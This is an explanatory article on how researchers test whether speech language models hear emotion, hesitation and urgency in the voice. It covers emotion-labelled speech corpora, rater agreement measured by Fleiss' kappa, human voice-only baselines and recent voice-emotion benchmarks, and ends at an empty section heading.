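# Whether speech language models can hear emotion, hesitation and urgency, and how this is tested

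## What the voice adds to the words, and how speech language models receive it

Speech language models are language models that take audio as input. Most earlier voice assistants gave the language model only a transcript, which records the words but not how the speaker said them. A model that receives the recording itself could respond to both, and researchers have begun to test whether it does. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of voice tests from the company Hume AI, notes that "I'm fine" can express reassurance, irritation, resignation, sarcasm or distress, depending on its timing, loudness, stress, intonation and voice quality.

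A spoken "yes" can lose information when it is transcribed. Suppose an automated agent asks two callers whether to cancel a flight. One says "yes" at once. The other says it after two seconds of silence, quietly and with rising pitch, perhaps because she is worried about the fee. Transcription software will usually write "Yes" for both. Some software also writes down an "um", and a question mark can partly indicate rising pitch, but ordinary spelling doesn't show loudness, pace or voice quality.

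Words also convey emotion. Someone who reads "I'm furious with you" can tell that the speaker is angry without hearing the voice. Evidence of emotion that a transcript preserves is called a lexical cue. Lexical cues make it hard to test whether a model hears emotion in the voice, because a model that calls an angry sentence angry may have used only the words.

### Emotion, hesitation and urgency

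A paralinguistic cue is anything in speech beyond the words that informs a listener, such as pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, voice quality, laughter or a sigh. Prosody is a narrower term that covers pitch, timing, loudness and stress. Listeners use paralinguistic cues to infer several things about a speaker.

Emotion is a state of the speaker, such as anger, fear or sadness. It may have begun long before the conversation and may have nothing to do with the listener. Hesitation is a sign in the delivery that the speaker is uncertain or reluctant. It can be a silence before an answer, a restart, or a filled pause, which is a sound such as "um" or "uh" made while planning what to say. Hesitation is ambiguous, because someone searching for a word can pause in much the same way as someone who would rather say no. Urgency means the speaker needs an answer or an action from the listener soon.

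Emotion, hesitation and urgency do not always occur together. A nurse can ask for a drug dose in a level voice and need it within the minute, while a grieving caller may be in no hurry. The three also call for different replies. Hesitation is often a reason to check before acting, and urgency is a reason to be brief. A system that recognises emotions well could therefore still mishandle hesitation and urgency, and a test that offers only emotion words as answers cannot reveal this.

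Ayllon and colleagues' benchmark tests emotion and hesitation separately from urgency. One test checks whether the agent responds appropriately to callers whose words confirm an action while their tone signals hesitation, fear, anger, confusion or reluctance. Another checks whether the agent stays useful and stable when it faces urgent callers, hostile callers or poor audio. In this second test, urgency seems to be more a strain on the system than information the system should act on.

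### From the speaker's state to the listener's action

A listener can only infer another person's state from outward cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this kind of inference in his lens model in the 1950s, and Klaus Scherer later applied the model to emotion in the voice. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) applies it to speech language models as a chain of three links. The speaker's state must change the sound of the speech (expression), the listener must register that change as a sign of the state (perception), and the listener must then take it into account when deciding what to do (utilisation, or use).

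The process can fail at any of these steps. A frustrated caller who keeps her voice level gives the system nothing to detect, and a bad phone line can have the same effect. A model can receive a recording of a caller who plainly sounds irritated and label it neutral. It can also label the recording correctly when asked, but then answer the caller just as it would answer a cheerful one.

Luo and colleagues measure each link on the same set of clips, in which a synthetic voice reads a task in a neutral or frustrated tone. For expression, they compare the scores that independent emotion-recognition software gives the two versions, and they also ask human listeners. For perception, they ask the model a tone question, which is a direct request to name the speaker's tone. Here, they instruct the model to ignore the content and answer "neutral" or "frustrated". For use, they compare how often the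 model gets the task right when it is read in each tone. They also compare the style of the responses, because a model could apologise or shorten its answer without becoming more or less accurate.

Taking all three measurements helps distinguish between two explanations for an unchanged answer. The model may have detected the frustration and sensibly solved the maths problem anyway, or it may have missed the frustration. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations counted both cases as robustness.

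Researchers can test whether a model perceives tone in two ways, which need to be distinguished because their results can differ. One is to ask the model about the tone. The other is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to identify the tone from the model's internal states. The probe may succeed even when the model's own answer is wrong.

### Two routes from sound to reply

A transcript pipeline is a voice system that turns speech into text, answers the text with a language model, and reads the answer aloud with a speech synthesiser. When the hesitant caller says "yes", the microphone records a waveform, a list of thousands of air-pressure measurements per second. A speech-recognition model converts the waveform into the word "Yes", which leaves out the long silence and the rising pitch. The language model reads that word together with the earlier conversation and writes a reply,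 probably confirming that it has cancelled the flight.

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that information could get lost between them. A developer can recover some of this information by adding an emotion classifier that writes a label beside the transcript. But the classifier can only use labels on its list, so a caller's reluctance is still lost if the list doesn't include "reluctant".

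A speech language model starts from the same waveform and never has to reduce it to text. An audio encoder first turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, each a long list of numbers describing a short stretch of the recording. A projector then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for written text. The language model takes in the converted vectors alongside any written instructions and produces its answer piece by piece. The output may be text, or the system may have further layers that generate speech.

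*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of several open models. In Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, the encoder derives from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and produces vectors of 1,280 numbers. The projector is a single linear map, which multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix to produce a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width the language model uses. The language model has 33 layers. A later model, Qwen2.5-Omni, has a nearly identical encoder and a projector of several layers, and its developers trained it to generate speech as well as text. Chroma-4B, built for spoken replies in a cloned voice, has no separate projector.

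In this second route, the silence and the rising pitch can reach the language model. Whether they do, and whether they affect its response, depends on training.

### The voice systems now in use

Any voice agent that takes spoken input and gives a spoken reply is a speech-to-speech system, whatever its internal design. OpenAI's systems have changed design twice. Advanced Voice Mode replaced the three-model chain with a single model that took in and produced audio but waited for its turn to speak. It treated silence as the end of the user's turn, so it could interrupt someone who had only paused briefly, which made it especially poorly suited to hesitant speakers.

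GPT-Live, which replaced it in July 2026, is full-duplex: it processes incoming audio while it produces its own. Many times a second it selects whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call another tool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the models can follow pauses, interruptions and changes in pace. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September. Its announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), reports that in early results from Speak, a maker of language-tutoring software, interruptions of learners fell by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. This helps people who hesitate, but it is an improvement in timing, and a system that waits for the slow "yes" can still miss the doubt in it and cancel the flight.

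GPT-Live also hands harder questions to a second model, which in the developers' version can be a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. A text model would receive any sign of reluctance only as words passed along by the voice model, so for these questions the design probably brings back some of the old pipeline's bottleneck.

The newest version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October 2026 and developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (the Liberty Times). The article lists improvements in pronunciation, speech recognition, the handling of letters and numbers, and the steadiness of the voice when the conversation switches language. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new version.

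Google's current models for live conversation are Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, announced on 15 September (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, the voice mode of Google's Gemini app (Li, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page also lists a translation model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which Google says preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch in the translated speech. If so, prosody passes from that system's input to its output, though copying a hesitant tone is a different task from recognising that the speaker is in doubt.

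Google has made more direct claims about tone. Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, wrote that the model, which Google released in March, was better than an earlier one at recognising pitch and pace, and at adjusting its response when users expressed frustration or confusion. They gave no figures for either claim. They did report a score of 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, a benchmark of instruction-following and long reasoning amid interruptions and hesitations. OpenAI likewise scores GPT-Live-1 on requests that contain pauses and self-corrections. A high score on such tests means that the system handled the request despite the hesitation, but doesn't show whether it took the hesitation as a sign of anything.

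Much of the research concerns models other than GPT-Live and the Gemini Live models. Luo and colleagues, for example, tested eight other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Results for one model may not hold for another in the same family, particularly when one receives a finished clip and the other a continuous conversation.

### Why a model might favour the words

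The way developers train speech language models gives a plausible reason to expect them to use tone poorly. An encoder like Whisper's learns by producing transcripts. A cheerful "I'm fine" and a bitter one have the same correct transcript, so training doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping them apart, and if anything, treating them alike makes transcription easier.

Developers usually train the language model on a vast amount of text before it receives any audio, so it first learns to get meaning from words alone. Many of the questions in audio training can also be answered from the words. Even a question about emotion can be answered this way when the words and the voice match, as they often do when someone is sad. A model that uses only the words will therefore be right most of the time, and training puts little pressure on it to learn the harder task of interpreting the voice.

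This hypothesis has two parts, which predict different results. If the encoder discards tone, a probe of its internal states should do no better than guessing. If the language model is at fault, the probe should succeed, but the model's answers should still follow the words. There is already evidence against the encoder discarding tone completely. Koduru and colleagues found that a probe could identify speaking styles from Whisper's encoder far more often than chance, although that encoder had learned only to transcribe. Failing to reward an encoder for keeping information puts less pressure on it to discard that information than a penalty would. Some prosody may even help with transcription, for instance by distinguishing a question from a statement.

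The training argument also suggests that a model trained to produce speech, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, is more likely to retain how speech sounds than one trained only to write text. Koduru and colleagues could look for this effect of the training objective by comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2-Audio, which only writes text but has nearly the same encoder and a language model from the same family.

### Naming a cue, using it and replying well

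Asking whether a model picks up on tone combines several questions that need different experiments. One is whether the model can name the cue. To test this, the experimenter plays the slow "yes" and asks whether the speaker sounds sure. The test is easy to run and to score against a label, but the question directs the model to the voice, which no caller would do. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can report the cue on request, but is weak evidence of how it would handle an ordinary call.

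An experimenter can test whether the model uses the cue unprompted by leaving tone out of the instructions and comparing its replies to the same words spoken in two voices. Ayllon and colleagues test whether spoken emotion improves a voice agent's performance by comparing a model that receives the audio with one that receives only the transcript. They report that some agents still rely largely on the transcript. A single sympathetic reply is weak evidence that a model heard emotion in the voice, because a system that receives only the transcript can also offer condolences when a caller says that her father has died.

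A test can also check whether the reply is appropriate, which usually takes human judgement. A model may react to the voice but do so badly, for example by giving an urgent caller a long, soothing speech. The appropriate reply also depends on the task. The answer to a maths problem is the same however irritably someone asks for it, and Luo and colleagues want a model to register the irritation without giving worse help. The two callers with the flight need different replies, because the first wants the booking cancelled and the second should probably hear about the fee before the agent does anything.

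## Emotion labels, speech recordings and how far human listeners agree

To test whether a model hears anger, a tester needs recordings labeled with the correct emotion. Transcription tests have a fairly obvious right answer because listeners mostly agree on the words in a clear recording. Listeners agree much less about the emotion, and commonly used emotion labels are based on different kinds of evidence.

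### What a label is evidence of

The simplest way to label a recording is to tell an actor which emotion to perform and use that instruction as the label. The label is then evidence of what the actor meant to convey, even if the performance is unconvincing. For that reason, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008), who recorded ten actors in two-person dialogues for *IEMOCAP*, used listeners' votes, which are evidence of how the speaker came across. A tester can also ask speakers what they felt, though people can misjudge their own state.

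Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, compared speakers' reports with listeners' votes on the same recordings. Six of the actors later labelled each turn in their own improvised scenes. They chose the listeners' majority label 60% of the time, while individual listeners chose it 79% of the time. Part of this gap arises because each listener's vote had helped to form the majority and the actors' votes had not. Busso and Narayanan therefore measured how agreement changed when they added one rater at a time to the others. Adding an actor lowered agreement slightly in all six cases, while adding a listener raised it in four of six.

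The actors also rejected every label on the list more often than the listeners did (9.6% of turns against 1.4%), and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "shocked". So listeners can agree with one another and still be wrong about the speaker. Six actors judging their own improvisations provide little evidence of how often this happens on real phone calls.

Some raters also had more information than the audio alone provides. Those who labelled IEMOCAP watched video and knew the earlier turns of the conversation. So did the raters of MELD, a corpus (a labelled collection of recordings) that Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) built from the sitcom *Friends* and described in *MELD*. The corpus labels the line "Great, now he is waving back" as "disgust". The words are cheerful, but the tone is flat and the speaker is frowning. A speech language model cannot see the frown, so a wrong answer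 on this clip is weaker evidence that the model hears emotion poorly than it seems.

### Categories, scales and divided votes

Most tests use a short list of categories, usually built around the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) plus "neutral". Busso, Bulut and colleagues note that a longer list can describe speech better but makes raters more likely to disagree. They added frustration and excitement to the usual seven. Frustration accounted for about a quarter of the turns on which raters agreed. Without that category, raters would have had to label those turns as anger, neutral or something else.

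Raters can instead score each clip on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and the label is their average on each scale. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to active, and dominance from weak to strong. Scales can separate cold anger from hot anger, which share a category. They can also blur distinctions that categories keep, since fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly aroused and differ mainly in dominance.

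Some newer tests use many more emotion labels. *EmoNet-Voice* has 40 emotion categories, and psychology experts rated how intensely each clip expressed them. The clips are synthetic, which made it possible to include sensitive states that recordings of real people often lack, but it is unclear how well the results carry over to natural speech.

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each emotion. If three of five raters call a clip angry and two call it neutral, the ordinary label is "angry" and the soft label is 0.6 angry and 0.4 neutral. A common way to score a model against a soft label is cross-entropy, which multiplies each share of the votes by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, then adds up the results. Lower scores are better. In this example, a model that gives 0.6 angry and 0.4 neutral scores 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and one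 that gives 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.85. Both would be marked correct against the ordinary label. A speech language model usually answers with a single word, so a tester who wants its probabilities has to ask many times or read them from the model's output layer.

Common practice, however, is to remove clips that divide raters. Organisers of a 2025 emotion recognition challenge left clips without an agreed label out of the test set, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (2026) discards clips marked "other" or "mixed", even though it studies the scales and not the categories. Removing these clips makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also makes the test easier than one based on ordinary speech.

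### The recordings most tests reuse

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the ten corpora in the table below and one other into a single test. Five of the ten are acted readings of short sentences. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) had each actor say "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in every emotion. *CREMA-D* (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) has more actors and twelve sentences. The largest corpus of natural speech is MSP-Podcast. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes its final release, which followed ten years of collecting. The details of TESS come from *Feature selection for emotion recognition in speech*, and those of SAVEE and ESD come from Chen and colleagues.

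| Corpus | Speakers and speech | Size | Emotion labels | Source of the label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 actors, 2 fixed sentences | 1,440 spoken clips | 8 categories, 2 intensities | Actor's instruction; 10 raters checked each clip | Kappa for voice alone 0.41 (normal intensity), 0.52 (strong) |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors, 12 fixed sentences | 7,442 clips | 6 categories, with intensity | Actor's instruction, plus votes from 2,443 online raters | Voice-only raters matched the instruction 40.9% of the time |
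| TESS | 2 actresses, aged 26 and 64, "Say the word ..." | 2,800 clips | 7 categories | Actor's instruction | No vote behind the label |
| SAVEE | 4 men, 15 sentences per emotion | 480 clips | 7 categories | Speaker's instruction | No vote behind the label |
| ESD, English part | 10 speakers, 350 sentences | 17,500 clips | 5 categories | Speaker's instruction | No vote behind the label |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, scripted and improvised dialogue | 10,039 turns, about 12 hours | 9 categories plus "other"; 3 scales | 3 raters per turn, with video | Kappa 0.27 |
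| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | More than 3,641 podcast speakers | 267,905 turns, 409 hours | 8 main categories plus "other"; 16 secondary; 3 scales | At least 5 raters per turn | Kappa 0.41 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1,000 speakers in online videos | About 23,450 segments, 66 hours | 6 emotions with intensity; sentiment | 3 online raters, with video | – |
| MELD | 407 speakers from *Friends* | About 13,700 utterances | 7 categories; sentiment | 3 raters, with video | Kappa 0.43 |
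| MUStARD++ | Television actors | 1,202 clips, half of them sarcastic | Separate emotions for the words and for the delivery | Raters, with video | – |

None of the ten has a label for urgency or for hesitation. MSP-Podcast's secondary labels "confusion" and "concern" probably come closest.

Fixed sentences are useful because they remove lexical cues. A transcript of "Dogs are sitting by the door" doesn't help a model choose between fear and joy, so any success above chance must come from the sound. SAVEE removes these cues only partly, although Chen and colleagues group it with the corpora of fixed neutral sentences. By their own description, only three of each speaker's fifteen sentences per emotion are common to all emotions, and two are specific to the emotion, so a model could learn something from the words.

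The drawback is that the speech is acted. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues argue that actors reading set sentences tend to exaggerate, and that systems trained on such recordings may fail on ordinary speech. *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion* (2023) offers some evidence that the gap is smaller than this suggests. It reports that raters perceived emotion about as strongly in acted clips as in natural ones, and that a classifier trained on either kind transferred equally well to the other. However, a classifier could transfer equally in both directions and still perform badly in each.

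Most natural speech in podcasts is emotionally flat, so Busso, Lotfian and colleagues used emotion-recognition software to pick out likely emotional clips from millions of segments and sent those to raters. Only 28% of the resulting turns are neutral. But some of the software judged the sentiment of the transcript, which will have favoured clips with emotional wording. This makes the corpus a weak test of whether a model detects emotion from the voice, although it suits studies of how emotion in speech is distributed across words and voice.

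In sarcastic speech, the words suggest one emotion and the delivery another. The MUStARD++ corpus has a label for each, so a tester can see which one a model's answer matches.

Scores on the same corpus are also hard to compare between papers. IEMOCAP has no official split into training and test recordings. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites an earlier finding that, mainly for this reason, others could not reproduce the results of about 81% of emotion-recognition papers that used IEMOCAP.

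### Fleiss' kappa

The kappas in the table measure how much raters agree beyond chance. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is common. If nearly every clip is neutral, two raters who say "neutral" without listening will agree nearly every time.

Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of raters per clip. For each clip, count the pairs of raters who gave the same answer and divide by the number of possible pairs. The average over all clips is the observed agreement, P. Then take each category's share of all the votes, square it, and add up the squares. This gives the agreement expected by chance, Pe. The formula is

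κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose three raters label four clips:

| Clip | Angry | Sad | Neutral | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Observed agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.583. Of the twelve votes, four are "angry", three "sad" and five "neutral", so chance agreement is (4/12)² + (3/12)² + (5/12)², or 0.347. Kappa is (0.583 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347), which is 0.36.

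Dropping clip 4, on which no two raters agreed, raises observed agreement to 0.778, chance agreement to 0.358, and kappa to 0.65, even though the raters are no better than before.

The same thing happens in published figures. IEMOCAP's raters had a kappa of 0.27 over all turns. On the 74.6% of turns where one label won the vote outright, it was 0.40. Poria and colleagues cite the 0.40 when they compare IEMOCAP with MELD's 0.43, which makes the two corpora look more alike than they are. (MELD's makers also dropped utterances on which all three raters differed, but there were only 89 of these.)

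An earlier set of labels for the *Friends* dialogues, made from transcripts alone, had a kappa of 0.34. Poria and colleagues attribute the increase to 0.43 in their own labels to the video, which is plausible. But they also replaced online workers with graduate students they had briefed, and removed a catch-all category called "non-neutral", so the voice and face may explain only part of the increase.

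Livingstone and Russo follow a convention that counts kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. These bands do not account for how many categories the raters had. When Busso, Bulut and colleagues merged happiness with excitement and put the rare emotions into one group, IEMOCAP's kappa for the same ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.35.

Training can raise agreement too. Two thirds of the ratings in MSP-Podcast come from 75 students, who received weekly reports on how well their ratings matched their colleagues'. Students whose agreement fell below a threshold had to practise on clips they had rated differently from the others, and then saw the others' answers. This surely reduced carelessness, which had been a serious problem with the online workers, some of whom had apparently used bots. It may also have taught the students a shared way of labelling, in which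 case the kappa of 0.41 overstates how far untrained listeners would agree.

### How well people do from the voice alone

Speech language models are best compared with people who hear the clip without seeing the speaker. On CREMA-D, these listeners were right 40.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among six options. Accuracy was 58.2% for people who saw only the face and 63.6% for those who had both face and voice. According to Cao and colleagues, people recognise anger and happiness well from the face or voice alone, but need both for disgust and fear.

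Livingstone and Russo's listeners did better on RAVDESS, identifying the emotion in 58% of voice-only clips at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity. They chose from eight emotions, and "calm" and "neutral" counted as correct for each other. The conditions were favourable, since Livingstone and Russo auditioned 58 actors, kept the 24 with the highest ratings, selected the clearest takes, and played them over headphones in soundproof booths. Because scores differed between the two corpora, neither should be treated as *the* human score for hearing emotion.

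A model can score higher than human listeners. Where the label is the actor's instruction, a classifier trained on CREMA-D might pick up regularities in how actors perform disgust that ordinary listeners miss. It could then score well above the human rate of 40.9% without being any better at understanding a caller. The human rate is more useful for interpreting a low score from a model that has had no such training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9% on Chen and colleagues' mixture of neutral-sentence clips, which is far from perfect but only six percentage points below 40.9%.

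When the label is a majority vote, the highest score a model can reliably reach depends on how stable the vote is. If 60% of all listeners would call a clip angry and 40% would call it neutral, a panel of five will label it "angry" about 68% of the time and "neutral" the rest. Over many such clips, a model that always gave the more popular answer would score 68%, and no model could reliably do better from the sound. Some of the errors that a benchmark counts against a model will come from this variation between panels, and there may be many on close clips.

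Human accuracy on majority-vote labels also needs careful interpretation, because the raters' own votes determine the label. IEMOCAP's raters matched the majority label 72% of the time on average. But if three people each give one answer, a majority label needs at least two votes, so the raters' average accuracy on these turns cannot fall below 67%. (Some raters gave two labels, which loosens this limit a little.) The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how well people recognise emotion. The 67% minimum does not apply to a model whose vote did not count towards the label.

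### Whether emotions have vocal signatures

So far the labels have been treated as more or less noisy readings of something real. Psychologists disagree about whether that is right.

In the classic study *Acoustic Profiles in Vocal Emotion Expression* (1996), Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer had twelve professional actors portray fourteen emotions using meaningless sentences, so that listeners could not judge the emotion from the words. Listeners chose the intended emotion 48% of the time, against a chance level of 7%. Banse and Scherer then measured the acoustics of 224 portrayals and found that the emotions had distinct profiles, which reflected more than how aroused the speaker sounded. A statistical classifier using those measurements confused much the same emotions as the listeners did.

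Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 review of 104 studies of vocal expression. Angry speech tends to be loud and fast, with a lot of high-frequency energy, while sad speech tends to be quiet, slow and low-pitched. Listeners identified the main emotions well above chance, even in speakers from other cultures, though they were somewhat more accurate with speakers from their own.

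Sceptics object that most of these studies used actors. If actors and listeners share conventions for sounding angry, listeners will recognise the performance whether or not angry people usually sound that way. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues developed the best-known version of this argument in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), although they reviewed research on faces, not voices. They ask whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected expression, and whether they make it only in that state. Scowling meets neither condition for anger. They estimate that people scowl in perhaps 30% of episodes of anger, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

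In 2014 Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues played emotional vocal sounds to Himba people in Namibia, who have little contact with other cultures, and asked them to describe the sounds in their own words. The listeners mostly distinguished pleasant from unpleasant sounds and did not produce the expected emotion categories. Disa Sauter and colleagues had earlier found that Himba listeners matched such sounds to emotions, but those listeners heard a short story about an emotion and chose between two sounds. Researchers still dispute how much of the agreement comes from the format of the question.

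Replying to Barrett and colleagues in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen, Sauter and others accepted much of the criticism. They argued that the problem was the six-emotion list, and that expression looks much more systematic when researchers allow for more emotions and for blends. In a separate study that year, Cowen, Laukka and colleagues collected 2,519 recordings by 100 actors from five cultures and played them to listeners in the United States and India. The two groups agreed more closely on categories such as fear or amusement than on valence and arousal. The categories also shaded into one another, and many recordings fell between two. Because these recordings also came from actors, the study cannot show whether the same patterns appear when nobody is performing. Cowen later founded Hume AI, the company behind RW-Voice-EQ Bench, so his view of emotion has already had some influence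 on how people test voice systems.

If Banse and Scherer are right, disagreement among raters is mostly noise that a tester can reduce with more raters or clearer recordings, and accuracy against one correct label per clip is a reasonable measure. On Cowen's view, many clips have two or three defensible labels, so such a test will mark some good answers wrong. IEMOCAP's raters called 18% of its "happy" turns "excited", and it would be unfair to count the same answer from a model as a failure to hear the emotion. Soft labels would handle such clips better.

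If Barrett and colleagues are right, and their argument also applies to the voice, a label cannot show what the speaker felt. It still records which emotion listeners from a particular culture chose when they had to pick from a particular list. Such labels are enough to test whether a model hears a clip roughly as those listeners do, which is all that many benchmarks require. They would not justify a company's claim to a call centre that its software detects which customers are angry.

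## Benchmarks that ask models to name or compare emotions

To test whether a model hears emotion, researchers usually play it a clip, ask a fixed written question, and compare the answer with the clip's label. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and fairly simple example. Speakers recorded short scripts in three assigned emotions each, using words that could plausibly fit all three, and a reviewer kept the clips in which the delivery matched the assigned emotion. The published set has 280 clips, 40 for each of seven labels. The model receives a clip and the seven labels, with an instruction to choose exactly one. Its score is the share of clips for which it picks the assigned emotion.

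Of the six systems compared, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored lowest, at 27.9%. Guessing would give 14.3%. Both models came out in May 2026. Debaupte and colleagues did not measure how well ordinary listeners do on these clips, so the gap between models and people is unknown. People would probably beat the 40.9% that listeners scored on CREMA-D's short sentences, since these clips last 30 seconds on average and a reviewer had to approve each one.

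### How the set-up of a test changes the score

Class balance affects scores because models give some answers more often than others. The six systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. GPT-Realtime-2 labelled 87.5% of the neutral clips correctly but averaged only 18% on the other six emotions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75% and 39%. If 70% of the clips had been neutral, as they might be in ordinary calls, and the rest had been spread evenly across the other emotions, the same rates would give GPT-Realtime-2 about 67% and Gemini about 64%. That would reverse their order, and a program that always answered "neutral" would score higher than both, at 70%.

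Merging labels can mislead in a similar way. Debaupte and colleagues also scored the answers as negative, neutral or positive, leaving out the surprised clips, and Gemini's accuracy rose to 66.2%. But two thirds of the remaining clips were negative, so a program that called every clip sad would have scored 66.7%.

Many researchers therefore report macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of clips with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

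F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Across Debaupte and colleagues' six systems, "neutral" had a precision of 24% and a recall of 76%, which gives an F1 of 0.37. "Fearful" had a precision of 78% and a recall of 15%, which gives 0.25. The systems rarely called a clip fearful but were usually right when they did.

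The wording of the question can matter more than the mix of clips. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gave two open models five versions of the same request. One asked for the label directly. The others had the model first transcribe the speech, describe its sound, do both, or do both and then explain its choice. On the TESS recordings, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio scored a macro-F1 of 74 out of 100 when it described the sound before answering, and 25 when it wrote both a transcript and a description. On CREMA-D, its score fell from 66 to 20 when it had to transcribe before answering. Actors in both corpora read fixed sentences, so the transcript gave no clue to the emotion, and writing it out may have led the model to rely more on the words. On recordings of natural or broadcast speech, transcribing first helped Qwen2-Audio in six of seven corpora.

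No single prompt wording suited both models. Qwen2-Audio most often did best when it described the sound, while NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 did best with the direct question on 25 of 35 corpora. A tester who tries only one prompt can easily mistake the effect of a poor prompt for an inability to hear emotion.

Scores also depend on the wording and order of the answer options. When Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, replaced each emotion word with a synonym and paraphrased its description, Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on the same clips fell from 0.288 to 0.208. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, found that four models' scores on three benchmarks of general audio understanding changed when the options were reordered. Models could also work out some answers from the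 question and options alone.

A fixed list of labels makes scoring simple if the model follows the format. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the sound and then give a probability for every label, their software could not read 93% of the answers. The score dropped almost to zero, but it did not measure how well the model hears. Bellver-Soler and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each option a letter and reading the probability of each letter from the model's output. Letting the model answer in its own words also avoids it, but then a person or another model has to decide whether "a bit fed up" counts as "frustrated".

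### Naming an emotion and comparing two clips

In Hume AI's RW-Voice-EQ Bench (July 2026), the best scores were much higher for comparing emotions than for naming them. Ayllon and colleagues played models 150 single clips and asked for the main emotion in each from a list of 48. The best model matched the label exactly on 34 clips (22.7%). They also played 200 pairs of clips, named an emotion, and asked which clip expressed it more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 88.5% of the pairs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash close behind.

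Part of the gap comes from guessing, which gives about 2% with 48 options and 50% with two. We can correct for this by subtracting the chance level from each score and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance. The 22.7% then becomes 21% and the 88.5% becomes 77%. Most of the gap remains, so the tasks themselves must differ in difficulty.

Naming emotions is harder because many of the 48 labels are close in meaning, and only the one that the corpus gives as primary counts as correct. A model that answers "distress" for a clip labelled "sadness" is marked wrong.

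In the comparison, the tester supplies the emotion, so the model doesn't have to choose between words for similar emotions. The model also has a second clip for reference, which helps because a loud voice on its own could belong to an angry person or to someone who always talks loudly. Similarly, many people can hear which of two musical notes is higher without being able to name either. The difficulty also depends on how much the two clips differ, and Ayllon and colleagues do not state a minimum difference.

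The 88.5% score is decent evidence that the best models can detect degrees of emotion in a recording, but weaker evidence that they do so from the voice, because Ayllon and colleagues did not repeat either test with transcripts alone. If the angrier clip also contains angrier words, a model could choose correctly from the words alone. Ayllon and colleagues also give no human score for either task.

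Another version of the test joined the two clips into one file with a beep between them. The strongest Gemini models stayed at 87–89%, while some open models fell to chance or below. Those open models may have had trouble keeping track of which clip was which, a problem that has little to do with emotion.

Hume has a commercial interest in such results. Hume AI's *The infrastructure for improving voice AI* offers tests that find where a voice model falls short, speech data for training, and measurements of expression. The company's announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, also offers custom evaluations to AI labs and businesses. Hume did not enter a model of its own in the emotion tests. Debaupte and colleagues tested Hume's emotion-measuring service, which scored 38.0% on their clips, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash.

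### Many corpora, many languages

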